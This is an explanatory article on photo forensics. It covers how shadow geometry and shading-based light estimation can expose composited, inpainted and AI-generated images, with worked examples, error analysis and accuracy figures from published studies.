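# Detecting AI-generated photographs by checking light and shadow

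## What lighting checks are and what question they answer

A lighting check is a forensic test of whether the light in a photograph could have come from one physical scene. Most of the evidence comes from cast shadows and shading. A cast shadow is the dark area an object makes on another surface by blocking the light. Shading is the change in brightness across a surface as it turns toward or away from the light, such as the gradual darkening around the side of a ball. In a genuine photograph, both depend on the same sun or lamp, so they have to be consistent with each other. If they aren't, an examiner has grounds to doubt the picture.

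The idea is older than AI image generation. During the 2004 US presidential election, a composite of two photographs circulated that appeared to show the candidate John Kerry next to the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. According to Longreads (2026), the case led Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher now at the University of California, Berkeley, to reason that people taken from different photographs should show detectable differences in lighting. Farid and others developed a family of tests from this idea and have since tried them on AI-generated images.

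A clear inconsistency in light or shadow can be strong evidence against a photograph's authenticity, while consistency proves little. As Farid writes in *From the darkroom to generative AI*, "We cannot differentiate between a flawless fake and the real thing." Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, treat shadows that no single light could produce as evidence of tampering, and shadows that one light could produce as only plausible. In one trial, they rotated an apple in a photograph without moving its shadow, and the picture still passed because the test allowed for some doubt about which part of the apple had cast the shadow. They also tested a 1969 photograph of the Moon landing whose shadows conspiracy theorists had called impossible, and found that one light could account for them. This rebuts an argument for forgery but doesn't establish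 where the astronaut was standing.

### Scene physics and pixel statistics

Lighting checks use physics to test whether the depicted scene could exist. Most automatic detectors of AI images instead use a network trained on large numbers of real and generated images, which picks up statistical differences between the two groups, many of them invisible to a viewer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) compiles 15 such statistical measurements from the forensic literature, including measures of frequency (how much of an image consists of fine detail and how much of broad patches), noise, texture and colour. The paper calls them "physical descriptors", which can be confusing because they describe the recorded signal and can be calculated without working out where the sun was in the scene.

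Physics-based checks attracted interest partly because they need no training data. A statistical detector learns from the output of particular generators (models that produce or edit images, usually from a text instruction) and may do badly on a new one. The geometric rules for shadows are the same whichever generator made the picture. Kee and colleagues added in 2013 that lighting survives compression and downsizing, so an examiner can work from a poor copy, and that it was hard to alter convincingly with commercial editing software. This last reason is weaker now that a generator can repaint a shadow along with the object.

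The other attraction is that an examiner can explain the result. In a Scientific American interview, *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid said that he does not tell a judge and jury that a thing is fake "because the computer told me so"; he names the trace he looked for and shows that he found it. Shadows suit this well, since a lawyer or an editor can follow lines on a print. Kee and colleagues similarly argue that people are poor judges of whether lighting looks right, but can argue sensibly about whether an analyst has matched a point on a shadow to the right part of the object. The computer can do the rest of the analysis.

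The method is labour-intensive. When Kee and colleagues taught it to five people with some photo-editing experience, training took an hour and analysing a single picture then took 30 minutes on average. All five reached the right result, though one drew a line that he later agreed was invalid.

Some newer systems fall between lighting checks and statistical detectors. *ClueAegis* (2026), a learned detector, includes shadow consistency among 12 forensic "skills" and uses separate models to pick out the objects and the shadows. Such a system may still not check the physics. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) is a benchmark that pairs each kind of physical error with the shortcut a model might take instead. For instance, removing a cast shadow may leave a smoothed patch, and a model that scores well by finding such patches would be a statistical detector.

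### Composites, inpainted photographs and generated images

How well a lighting check works depends on how someone made the picture. Farid developed his methods for composites, which are images assembled from parts of two or more photographs. Each part keeps the light of its original scene, so the light is correct within each part but doesn't match across the join. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Farid explains that he and his colleagues had this kind of Photoshop work in mind, and that the technique was effective because forgers find it hard to match a scene's three-dimensional geometry in a flat editing program. The check may still find no conflict if the forger combines photographs taken under similar light.

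Inpainting means having a model fill or replace one region of an existing image. The result is harder to detect with lighting checks because the model adapts the new region to the rest of the photograph. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives one illustrative example, in which Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, fills a blanked-out area of a real photograph with a shadow that follows the real light. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale test in which 16 models inserted a matte grey sphere into real indoor photographs with known light directions. The median error in the direction of the light on the sphere ranged from about 11 degrees for the best model to about 35 for the worst. A forger who uses inpainting therefore usually starts with light that is roughly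 right.

In an inpainted photograph, everything outside the edited region is still a record of real light, so an examiner can compare the new region with it. But many edits add nothing that a lighting check can compare. For example, changing the words on a placard adds no shadow, so the shadows in the picture remain consistent with one another.

A fully generated image has no genuine part and no join to look for, so the examiner can only compare parts of the image with each other. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, examined pictures from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator that year, and described their geometry and shadows as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". He asked for three cubes on a sunny pavement. The shadows generally looked reasonable at first glance, but in each of the 25 pictures he analysed, a single sun could not have cast them all.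 To catch such an error, an examiner needs several objects with clear shadows in the same frame, which a portrait against a plain wall may not have.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

In traditional computer graphics, an artist builds the objects in three dimensions and places the lamps and a virtual camera. A program then calculates from this scene which surfaces the light reaches, so the shadows are correct.

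A diffusion model, the design behind many image generators, has no such scene to work from. Its training begins with real pictures, to which a fixed procedure adds random noise in stages. At stage $t$ the noisy version is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the original picture (or a compressed version of it), $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0, so that by the end almost nothing but noise remains. The network learns to predict the noise that the procedure added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, while an encoded version of the user's text steers the predictions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process as a gradual refinement of coarse structures into fine details.

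No one enters the position of a lamp, the shape of an object or the focal length of a camera at any step. The network learns about shadows only as far as they help it predict noise, and a shadow that points a few degrees the wrong way presumably adds very little to its prediction error. This is the reason to expect generated shadows to be wrong.

Some accounts turn that expectation into a rule. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'* (2025) states flatly that AI-generated photos lack coherent vanishing points. A vanishing point is the point in an image at which lines that are parallel in the scene appear to meet, as railway tracks do. Shadow checks use similar geometry, because lines drawn from points on a shadow through the parts of the object that cast them should all meet at the light. PetaPixel's claim was too strong even for DALL·E 2. In the 25 kitchens that Farid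 generated in 2022, the lines of the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the edges of the counter-tops did not match them.

A model can also learn a good deal about a scene without being given that information. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for such information in an early version of Stable Diffusion, which had received no depth information in training. They trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal activity to separate the main object's pixels from the background. On a scale of overlap from 0 to 1, its output scored 0.85 against labels from a specialist program, compared with 0.30 for the same classifier on an untrained copy of the network. A similar probe recovered the relative distance of each part of the scene. Both signals appeared within the first five of 15 steps, while the picture still looked like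 noise to a person. When the researchers altered the internal activity to shift the main object sideways, the object in the finished picture tended to move too. This experiment matters most because it indicates that the network uses the information when it makes the image.

Zhan and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's internal features was good at deciding whether a given shadow in a real photograph belonged to a given object. However, features that match a shadow to its object may not be enough to determine exactly where the shadow should fall.

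Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, lightly retrained a more recent generator, Nano Banana Pro, to report the geometry of photographs. It then estimated surface normals, the directions perpendicular to each surface, with a mean error of 18.9 degrees across four datasets, compared with 19.6 for the best specialist model. Some of that accuracy may come from the retraining, which included computer-rendered examples, but the added material was a very small share of the mix. The result is impressive as computer vision but still approximate as a basis for casting shadows. A generator that represents shape and light only approximately would probably produce shadows that look right but fail a geometric check. Nothing in the design guarantees that failure, so each generator has to be tested.

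### What a useful check needs

The picture has to contain usable evidence, and an overcast sky produces no crisp shadows. Kee and colleagues' method also assumes a single dominant light, so it suits sunlit scenes and flash photographs but not a room with several lamps. Even in a suitable scene, the examiner needs points that can be confidently matched to their shadows, such as the corner of a box or the tip of a cone.

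A lighting check also works only if the generator gets the light wrong by more than the examiner's margin of error. In *How to Detect Faked Photos* (American Scientist, 2017), Farid warns that even slight errors in choosing points and lines can lead to wrong conclusions. If generators improve enough, their mistakes will fall within that margin. Farid wrote in 2022 that full consistency might be just a matter of time, and he expects nearly all forensic techniques to have a limited shelf life. But Giroux and colleagues, who studied 16 models released over four years, found no clear improvement over time in the direction of the light.

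A lighting check also has to pass genuine photographs. A false alarm is a genuine photograph that the check flags as inconsistent, and a missed fake is a fake that it passes. Farid told Scientific American that the hardest thing is to keep false alarms really low, because people ignore a system that keeps raising them, as they ignore car alarms in the street.

Researchers often report a detector's performance as its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't determine what score should count as suspicious, so it doesn't show how many real photographs a detector would wrongly flag.

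Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photographs, 50 of them fake, and uses a check that catches 40% of fakes and raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine pictures. The check would flag 20 fakes and about ten genuine photographs, so about two thirds of the flagged pictures would be fake, compared with 5% of all the pictures received. Passing the check changes the odds much less, since about 3% of the pictures that pass would still be fake. If the false alarm rate were 10% instead, the check would flag the same 20 fakes along with 95 genuine photographs, and more than four out of five flagged pictures would be genuine.

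## The geometry of cast shadows

### The shadow line

A point on the ground is in shadow when something blocks the straight path between it and the light. In American Scientist, Farid derives the main rule of shadow analysis from this fact. A box blocks the path from every point inside its shadow but not from points outside it, so the path from the shadow's edge must graze the edge of the box. A straight line from a corner of the shadow through the corner of the box that cast it will therefore eventually reach the light.

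The same holds in a photograph, because a camera records straight lines as straight lines (apart from lens distortion, which the examiner has to correct first). If the examiner draws a line on the print from a shadow point through the matching object point, the light lies somewhere along that line. A second object and its shadow give a second line, and the two cross at the light projection point, the point in the image plane where the light source would appear. Lines from all other shadow points through their matching object points have to pass through it too. This point is usually outside the frame, so the examiner extends the lines past the edge.

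The rule works for a desk lamp as well as for the sun, and for shadows on any surface. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, analysed a photograph of a city street where part of a sign's shadow fell on the wall of a building, and the line from that shadow through the sign still led to the sun. He then pasted in a car from an unrelated photograph. The lines from its shadow through the car missed the point where the street's lines met, though few people would notice anything wrong by looking.

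### Why parallel shadows can look crooked

These lines are different from the directions in which the shadows lie, though the two are easy to confuse. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel when they reach the ground, so upright posts on level ground cast parallel shadows. In a photograph, perspective makes those shadows converge, just as it does railway tracks, but some people expect them to look parallel. Royal Museums Greenwich's *The Moon landings were faked. Apollo 11 didn't happen* describes an Apollo 11 picture in which two shadows point in different directions. Conspiracy theorists took this as proof of several studio lamps, but perspective caused it. Anyone can see the same effect outdoors when the sun is low.

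Wijntjes and de Ridder, in *Shading and shadowing on Canaletto's Piazza San Marco*, explain that sun shadows on flat, level ground converge at a point on the horizon, unless they run parallel to the picture plane, in which case they stay parallel. Canaletto, a Venetian master of architectural perspective, had trouble with this rule. In his 1742 view of the square, the flagpoles' shadows do not meet at the horizon, and the people's shadows have hardly any consistent perspective. In most of his other paintings he avoided the problem by having the sun shine from the side, so that every shadow lies straight across the canvas. Modern viewers also had trouble in the experiment reported in *Cast shadows in wide perspective* (2011). They made huge systematic errors when adjusting one pole's shadow to fit another's in very wide pictures.

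Uneven ground can change the angle of shadows. Clavius' *terrain and shadow*, a web page answering claims that NASA faked the Moon landings, shows a row of trees on a slope casting shadows at a different angle from a row on level ground. Lines drawn along these shadows may not meet at a common point. But a line from a point on a shadow through the part of the tree that cast it still leads to the sun, however steep the slope.

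### Light in front of the camera, behind it or at infinity

A little algebra shows why the sun's parallel rays meet at one point in the picture, and where that point is. Put the camera at the origin, with $X$ to the right, $Y$ up and $Z$ straight ahead. A scene point $(X, Y, Z)$ appears in the image at $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$, where $f$ is the focal length. Let $S$ be a shadow point and $D = (D_x, D_y, D_z)$ the direction towards the sun. The ray from the shadow to the sun consists of the points $S + tD$, for growing values of $t$, and these appear at

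$$\left(f\,\frac{S_x+tD_x}{S_z+tD_z},\ f\,\frac{S_y+tD_y}{S_z+tD_z}\right) \longrightarrow \left(f\,\frac{D_x}{D_z},\ f\,\frac{D_y}{D_z}\right) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The result does not depend on the shadow point $S$, so the rays from every shadow in the scene end at the same point. *Recurrence-based Vanishing Point Detection* (2024) uses the same expression for the vanishing point of any set of parallel lines. The sun's projection point is the vanishing point of its rays. For a nearby lamp at $(L_x, L_y, L_z)$, the projection point is $(fL_x/L_z,\ fL_y/L_z)$.

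If the sun is in front of the camera, $D_z$ is positive, and the point lies above the horizon when the camera is level. Each line runs from the shadow through the object to the light.

If the sun is behind the camera, $D_z$ is negative and both coordinates change sign, so a sun high behind the photographer's right shoulder projects to the lower left. The lines still meet, but the order along each one is now object, shadow, meeting point. In sunlight, the camera's own shadow would also fall at the meeting point. Farid warns that a light that seems to be below the frame is not evidence of forgery. Painters have long used the same idea for light from behind the viewer. *Learning about Shadows from Artists* (Fourquet, 2010) describes how they draw a "pseudo-light" where the line from the light through the viewer's eye meets the picture.

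In the remaining case, the sun is directly overhead, directly to one side, or on the arc between. $D_z$ is then zero, the projection point is infinitely far away, and the lines on the print are parallel. An examiner usually doesn't know where the sun was, so Farid treats the shadows as plausible if all the lines meet at a common point in any of the three cases.

### A worked example with three objects

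Suppose a photograph contains three objects with sharp corners. The positions below are in pixels from the top left of the picture, with $y$ increasing downward, so a negative $y$ is above the frame.

| Object point | Its shadow | Step from shadow to object | Where the line reaches $y = -800$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (300, 400) | (250, 700) | 50 right, 300 up | (500, −800) |
| (600, 400) | (625, 700) | 25 left, 300 up | (500, −800) |
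| (900, 450) | (980, 700) | 80 left, 250 up | (500, −800) |

The first line moves 50 pixels to the right for every 300 pixels it rises, so 1,200 pixels above the object it is 200 pixels further right, at (500, −800). The other two lines pass through the same point, so a single light 800 pixels above the top of the picture accounts for all three shadows.

Hand-drawn lines almost never meet this neatly. Farid therefore uses least squares to find the point $v$ that comes closest to all of them. If $p_i$ is any point on line $i$ and $n_i$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the line, the distance from $v$ to the line is $|n_i^T(v-p_i)|$. Minimising the sum of the squared distances over $m$ lines gives

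$$v = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i n_i^T\right)^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i n_i^T p_i .$$

The formula works unless all the lines are parallel, when the matrix has no inverse.

Suppose a forger has moved the third shadow 20 pixels to the right, to (1000, 700). Its line reaches the height of the light at $x = 400$, so it misses the light by 100 pixels. The best meeting point for the three lines shifts to about (486, −620), and the lines pass it at distances of 16, 28 and 13 pixels. The second object's line misses by the most, even though its shadow is correct. Least squares spreads the disagreement over all the lines, so a bad fit is a reason to suspect the picture but doesn't identify the false shadow. Three lines aren't enough to identify it, since any two of them cross somewhere. If nine of ten lines met at a point, the tenth shadow would be the obvious suspect.

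### Clicking errors and near-parallel lines

The 20-pixel change grew to 100 because of where the object sits on the line. The third object point is 250 pixels above its shadow, and the light is another 1,250 pixels above the object. If the shadow end of the line moves, the line turns about the object point like a seesaw with one arm five times as long as the other. In general,

$$\text{miss at the light} = \text{shift of the shadow} \times \frac{\text{height from object to light}}{\text{height from shadow to object}} .$$

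If an examiner clicks 2 pixels to one side of the true shadow corner, the line moves by 10 pixels at the light, far less than the forger's 100. A 2-pixel mistake on the object corner moves it by 12 pixels, because the line then turns about the shadow corner, which is further from the light than the object corner is.

These mistakes can add up, though. If all six points in the example were off by 2 pixels sideways, in the worst possible combination, the lines in the forged picture still couldn't meet, but at 3 pixels they could. So the same 20-pixel forgery is detectable in a sharp picture but may not be in a slightly blurred one. Shadows close to the object that cast them are the least reliable, because the short distance between the two points magnifies any error.

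Small clicking errors can also move the intersection of near-parallel lines a long way. For example, one object is at (600, 400) with its shadow directly below at (600, 700), and another is at (900, 400) with its shadow at (908, 700). The lines joining each object to its shadow meet far above the image, at $y = -10{,}850$. If the examiner clicks the second shadow 2 pixels too far right, the intersection moves down to $y = -8{,}600$. If the click is 2 pixels too far left, it moves up to $y = -14{,}600$. At 8 pixels too far left the lines are parallel, and at 10 they meet below the image at $y = 45{,}400$, which would put the sun behind the camera.

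This happens when the light's direction is nearly parallel to the image plane, when the photographer used a long lens (a larger $f$ pushes the point further out), or when the objects are close together in the frame. Estimating vanishing points poses the same problem. The method in *Novel 3D Scene Understanding Applications From Recurrence in a Single Image* (2022) improves its estimates by ignoring pairs of lines that cross at less than a set angle.

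A forensic examiner may have too few shadows to discard any, and near-parallel lines still contain useful information. An error of two pixels over a length of 300 pixels turns a line by less than half a degree, so the direction towards the light is well determined even when its distance is not. A shadow whose line runs 20 degrees away from its neighbours' in such a picture is still suspicious. The examiner needs a method that doesn't depend on one exact meeting point.

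### Wedges instead of lines

Kee and colleagues provided such a method in 2013 while working mainly on a different problem, that most shadows have no sharp corners. The shadow of a ball or a coat has a clear edge, but it is hard to tell exactly which part of the object cast a given point on that edge. Earlier work on shadows in paintings needed exact matches, so it could use only a few shadows in a picture.

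When an examiner can't tell exactly which point on an object cast a given point in its shadow, they can draw a wedge instead of a single line. The wedge is formed by two lines from the shadow point, one on each side of the part of the object that could have cast it. James O'Brien, who helped develop the method, explained to Than (2013), in *New Technique Analyzes Shadows to Spot Photo Fakes*, that the true line must be somewhere inside the wedge, even if nobody knows where. The wedge extends indefinitely beyond the picture, and the light must be inside it. The less certain the match between shadow and object, the wider the wedge. If the light is behind the camera, the wedge points away from the object.

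An examiner can also use attached shadows, the dark sides of objects that block their own light, such as the far side of a fold in a shirt. The examiner draws a line along the boundary where the surface turns away from the light. The light must be on the bright side of that line, which rules out half of the image plane. Each line is weak evidence, but clothes and faces provide many of them. The software suggests the boundary's direction from the change in brightness around the point the examiner chooses, and the examiner can correct it.

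Each of these shadow constraints becomes one or two inequalities. If $p_i$ is a point on a boundary line and $n_i$ is perpendicular to it, pointing to the permitted side, a light at $x$ satisfies the constraint when

$$n_i \cdot (x - p_i) \ge 0 .$$

A wedge needs two such inequalities and an attached shadow needs one. The question is then whether any $x$ satisfies all of them at once. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear inequalities, can answer this quickly. The program gives every inequality some slack $s_i$, the amount by which it has to relax that inequality, and looks for the light position that needs the least slack in total:

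$$\text{minimise } \sum_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_i \cdot (x - p_i) \ge -s_i, \quad s_i \ge 0 .$$

If the total slack is zero, one light can account for all the shadows. The program then repeats the calculation with the signs of $n_i$ reversed, for a light behind the camera. The picture fails the test only if the total is above zero both times. Parallel lines are not a problem, because the wedges around them spread out and overlap at finite distances too.

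The wedge makes the test more cautious. In the worked example, the forger's shadow at (1000, 700) failed when the examiner knew that the corner at (900, 450) had cast it. Suppose instead that the object has a rounded top, and the examiner knows only that the casting point was between $x = 900$ and $x = 920$. At the height of the light, the wedge then runs from $x = 400$ to $x = 520$. This range includes the true light at $x = 500$, so the forged picture passes.

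When a picture fails, the examiner also wants to know which shadows conflict. The software starts with two constraints chosen at random and adds others until no light satisfies them all. It repeats this many times and keeps the smallest conflicting set. In a composite of an angel figurine on a cloth, the software reduced the examiner's 31 constraints to a conflict between three shadows, one that the angel's chin cast on her neck and two on the cloth, which are much easier to show to a court than the full set. However, other conflicting sets may be just as small, and finding one doesn't show which of its constraints is false.

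After the first constraint, the software displays the range of directions that would agree with the constraints so far, so that the examiner can skip shadows that would add nothing. This feature deserves some caution because it also lets the examiner see which wedge would produce a conflict before drawing it. In a disputed case, having a second person draw the wedges without the display would be a useful safeguard.

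### How well the wedge test performed

Kee and colleagues first measured how much a set of constraints narrows down the position of the light. They rendered a scene of simple objects under 147 different lights, 49 of them distant and 98 nearby, and checked how often random light positions satisfied the constraints from the scene. A random position satisfied one constraint with a median probability of 0.73, so a single forged shadow has a good chance of looking consistent by luck. The probability fell to 0.25 with three constraints, 0.10 with five, 0.05 with eight and 0.01 with twenty.

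Next they simulated about a million composites, in which one light fell on some of the seven objects and a different light on the rest. From these they drew about 150 million sets of between 5 and 60 constraints. Detection depended heavily on the number of constraints and on the angle between the two lights in the picture. To catch 80% of the fakes, the test needed the lights to differ by 100 degrees with 10 constraints, 35 degrees with 20 constraints, and 10 degrees with 50 constraints.

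The test also passed every authentic scene, as expected, because a correctly drawn wedge always contains the light. In practice, false alarms will come from badly drawn wedges, and the simulations are little help in estimating how common those are. The paper's only evidence on this is the trial in which one of five new users drew an invalid line.

The simulations may also understate what a careful examiner can do with a few good shadows, because two thirds of the simulated constraints were attached shadows, which rule out fewer light positions than a narrow wedge does. A few sharp corners, well spread across the picture, can narrow down the light's position more than dozens of vague folds. In a separate demonstration, the researchers put a floating sphere from one rendered scene into another where the light differed by a median of only 3.6 degrees, and eight constraints were enough to expose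 it.

The method also worked on more natural pictures. In a frame from a television advertisement, a boy flies through the air to dunk a basketball while his parents watch. The shadows of the parents and the house are consistent with a single light, but the boy's shadow is not consistent with theirs. In another test, the researchers took a toy dinosaur and its shadow from one photograph and inserted them into another taken with the lamp in a different place. The uneven surface under the dinosaur made its shadow hard to judge by eye, but the test detected the inconsistency with 10 constraints. These are all composites or edits made by hand, so they show that the geometry works but not how often a generator's images would fail the test.

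### What a pass means

A picture passes if at least one position in the image plane satisfies all the constraints. Each such position matches infinitely many possible lights in the scene, all along the same line of sight, from a lamp close to the camera to the sun. Calculating the sun's actual height above the horizon requires more information about the camera.

A picture can also pass with shadows of the wrong length. According to Fourquet, a painter needs two lines to place a shadow on the ground. One runs from the light through the top of the object. The other runs along the ground, from the point directly below the light through the point directly below the object's top. The shadow's tip falls where the two lines cross. The forensic test checks only the first line. In the worked example, a forger could slide the first shadow from (250, 700) to (240, 760). The shadow would be too long,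 but it would still be on its line, so the picture would pass. Kee and colleagues made such a forgery by moving a toy robot's shadow along the lines from the light, and it passed their test.

An examiner who can see where the object stands could catch this by adding the painter's second line, but would have to assume that the ground is flat, which the shadow-line rule does not require. A forger who knows the rule can also use it to place a false shadow correctly, so the researchers recommended combining the test with other estimates of the lighting. *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2014) added constraints from shading to the same kind of linear program.

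With exact matches, a picture containing only two shadows will usually pass, because two lines that aren't parallel always cross. It fails only when the crossing point lies beyond the object on one line and beyond the shadow on the other, which would require the light to be both in front of the camera and behind it.

### Two lamps

Everything so far assumes a single dominant light. A second lamp gives each object a second shadow, and the lines from those shadows lead to the second lamp. Suppose the worked example also has a lamp that projects to (1300, −800). The object point at (600, 400) might cast another shadow at (425, 700). An examiner who used this shadow for the second object, and the original shadows for the other two, would find that one line missed the others' meeting point by 800 pixels, which would be a false alarm because the photograph is genuine.

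The basic test doesn't apply when an object casts two shadows, which are usually easy to see. A strong reflection, for example from a large window, can also cause a second shadow. The examiner can sometimes sort the lines into two groups and check that the lines in each group meet at one point. This test is weaker because a false shadow could fit either group.

Shadows are harder to analyze in a room where each lamp reaches only some of the objects. Every object may then have just one shadow, so the examiner has no warning that there are two lights. Farid advises applying the analysis only to regions that clearly share a single light. If the shadows at one end of a room conflict with those at the other, a second lamp is a plausible explanation. A second light is rarely a plausible explanation in a sunlit street, so the cubes on a sunny pavement that Farid requested from DALL·E 2 were a fair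 test of the generator.

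## Estimating light direction from shading

A shadow check needs a visible shadow and the object that cast it. A picture of two people from the chest up may contain neither, but light still leaves a gradient of brightness across their faces and clothes. If they were standing side by side in the sun, both gradients should indicate the same light direction.

### The matte-surface model

The basic methods assume a Lambertian surface, which is an ideally matte one, rather like chalk. It scatters light equally in all directions, so its brightness doesn't depend on where the camera is. It depends on how directly the surface faces the light, because a tilted surface spreads the same beam over a larger area. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, gives the model for a single distant light as

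$$I = L \cdot N + A .$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of a pixel and $N$ is the surface normal, a vector of length 1. $L$ points towards the light, and its length is the light's strength. $A$ is ambient light, which reaches every part of the object equally. The dot product $L \cdot N$ is the light's strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $L$ and $N$. With a strength of 100 and ambient light of 50, a patch that faces the light has a brightness of 150, a patch tilted 60 degrees away has 100, and a patch edge-on to the light has 50. Beyond 90 degrees the dot product is negative, but a light can't make a surface darker, so the equation holds only on the lit side.

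An examiner wants to solve the equation for the light direction. The pixels give the brightness $I$, but a photograph doesn't record which way each surface was facing.

### Reading the direction from an outline

In 2005 Micah Johnson and Hany Farid got round this by using the object's outline. Where the side of a head curves out of sight, the surface is edge-on to the camera, so its normal lies in the image plane, at right angles to the outline. An examiner can measure that direction on the print. If the normal makes an angle $\varphi$ with the horizontal, the model becomes

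$$I(\varphi) = L_x \cos\varphi + L_y \sin\varphi + A .$$

There are three unknowns, so three points are enough in principle. Suppose the outline of a grey ball has a brightness of 110 at the far right, 130 at the top and 149 midway between them. The only solution is $L_x = 60$, $L_y = 80$ and $A = 50$, which puts the light 53 degrees above the horizontal, to the right. In practice, the examiner uses many more points and fits them by least squares.

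The outline gives no information about $L_z$, the part of the light's direction that runs towards or away from the camera. A lamp in front of the ball and a lamp behind it can therefore produce the same estimate.

Saboia, Carvalho and Rocha (2011), in *Eye Specular Highlights Telltales for Digital Forensics*, say the 2005 method assumes that the surface is matte, reflects the same share of light everywhere, and is lit only by a point source infinitely far away. Breaking the second assumption can cause a large error. If someone painted the top of the ball so that it reflected half as much light, its brightness would be 65 instead of 130, and the same three equations would put the light at 36 degrees, an error of 17 degrees. They would also give a negative value for the ambient light, which should warn the examiner, but a less extreme change of colour might not.

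The method doesn't require a digital picture or even a photograph. Stork and Johnson describe its use on paintings in *Recent developments in computer aided analysis of lighting in realist fine art*.

### Several lights and nine coefficients

Few scenes have only one light. Outdoors, the blue sky lights a face as well as the sun does, and a room may have two lamps and a window. Johnson and Farid (2007), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries in Complex Lighting Environments*, replaced the single arrow with a lighting environment, a description of the light arriving from all directions. It is a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns called spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do in the analysis of sound. The brightness of pixel $k$ is

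$$I_k = \pi\, l_{0,0} Y_{0,0} + \frac{2\pi}{3} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} l_{1,m} Y_{1,m}(N_k) + \frac{\pi}{4} \sum_{m=-2}^{2} l_{2,m} Y_{2,m}(N_k) .$$

Each $Y$ is one of the patterns, and each $l$ is the coefficient that weights it. The factors $\pi$, $2\pi/3$ and $\pi/4$ show how strongly each order affects a matte surface. They shrink at higher orders because a matte surface gathers light from a whole hemisphere, which blurs fine detail in the lighting, so nine patterns are usually enough.

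If the normal is $(x, y, z)$, with $x$ to the right, $y$ up and $z$ towards the camera, the patterns are as follows, apart from constant factors.

| Order | Patterns | What they represent | On an outline, where $z = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | $1$ | Ambient light | Measurable |
| First | $x,\ y,\ z$ | Light from left or right, top or bottom, front or back | $x$ and $y$ are measurable; $z$ vanishes |
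| Second | $xy,\ x^2-y^2,\ xz,\ yz,\ 3z^2-1$ | More complex directional patterns | $xy$ and $x^2-y^2$ are measurable; $xz$ and $yz$ vanish; $3z^2-1$ is constant |

The second-order patterns matter when, for example, two equal lamps light a ball from opposite sides. The ball is bright on the left and right and darker in the middle. The lamps' first-order terms cancel, so the second-order terms must account for the difference in brightness.

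The equation is linear in the coefficients, so $p$ pixels give $p$ linear equations, which can be written together as

$$M\,l = b, \qquad l = (M^T M)^{-1} M^T b .$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $M$ contains the nine patterns evaluated at normal $N_k$, each multiplied by its factor. The vector $b$ contains the measured brightnesses, and the second expression is the least-squares solution. It requires at least nine pixels whose normals differ enough to distinguish the patterns.

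An outline can supply only five coefficients: the ambient one, two of the first order and two of the second. The ambient coefficient also includes any contribution from the pattern $3z^2-1$, because that pattern has the same value all the way round an outline and the fit can't separate it from ambient light.

Noise can also throw off a fit to five coefficients. Riess, Unberath and colleagues (2016), in *Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments*, give the remedy, which is to minimise

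$$\lVert M l - b \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert C l \rVert^2 .$$

The matrix $C$ has 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 on its diagonal, so the second term penalises large coefficients, especially those of higher order. The examiner chooses $\mu$, which sets the strength of the penalty.

### How accurate outlines are

Riess and colleagues tested the 2007 outline method on photographs they had lit themselves. They first photographed ten people standing against a wall, lit by a lamp from the right, the upper right or above. The median error over these 30 pictures was 10.7 degrees. The researchers then photographed one seated person in nine scenes with different mixtures of light and dark clothing, using flashes from three directions. The median error over these 27 pictures was 15.1 degrees.

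These figures are somewhat flattering. Each outline had to stay on a single material, and the researchers always used whichever outline turned out to be the most accurate, which the examiner of a disputed photograph can't do. On the other hand, the method assumes parallel rays, and the lamps were only about two metres away or less. The researchers calculated that this could add as much as 9 degrees of error, which wouldn't arise in sunlight.

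The range of directions that the outline faces also matters. In one demonstration, a blue sweater covered different parts of a person's body in three photographs, with the light always at 44 degrees. Estimates from the sweater alone were 74, 85 and 33 degrees, but pooling the outlines from all three photographs gave 43 degrees. A short stretch of outline tends to pull the estimate towards the direction it faces, so it can give an accurate estimate by luck if it faces the light.

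A longer outline usually crosses several materials, and the method can interpret dark material as a lack of light. In one picture, a man in a black T-shirt was lit from the upper right, but the method placed the source at the lower right because his shirt was dark. Across the first set of pictures, mixing materials in this way raised the median error from 10.7 to 40.2 degrees.

The researchers dealt with this by looking for places where two materials face almost the same way. Under the same light, any difference in brightness there must come from the materials, so the program can work out a correction factor and apply it to the rest of the outline. This cut the median error in the second set from 15.1 to 7.8 degrees. In the first set, the median error was 12.6 degrees, slightly worse than with the best single-material outlines. The researchers also advise tracing a line two or three pixels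 inside the object's edge and leaving out hair, beards, metal and folds in clothing.

Results on a wider range of objects are much worse. In *Gradient-Based Illumination Description for Image Forgery Detection*, Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019) tested the outline method on a laboratory collection of about 1,000 objects, each photographed under five single lights. The median error was 25 degrees overall, about 11 degrees when the light came from above and about 35 when it came from low on either side. The collection includes flat, cylindrical and shiny objects, many of which an examiner would reject.

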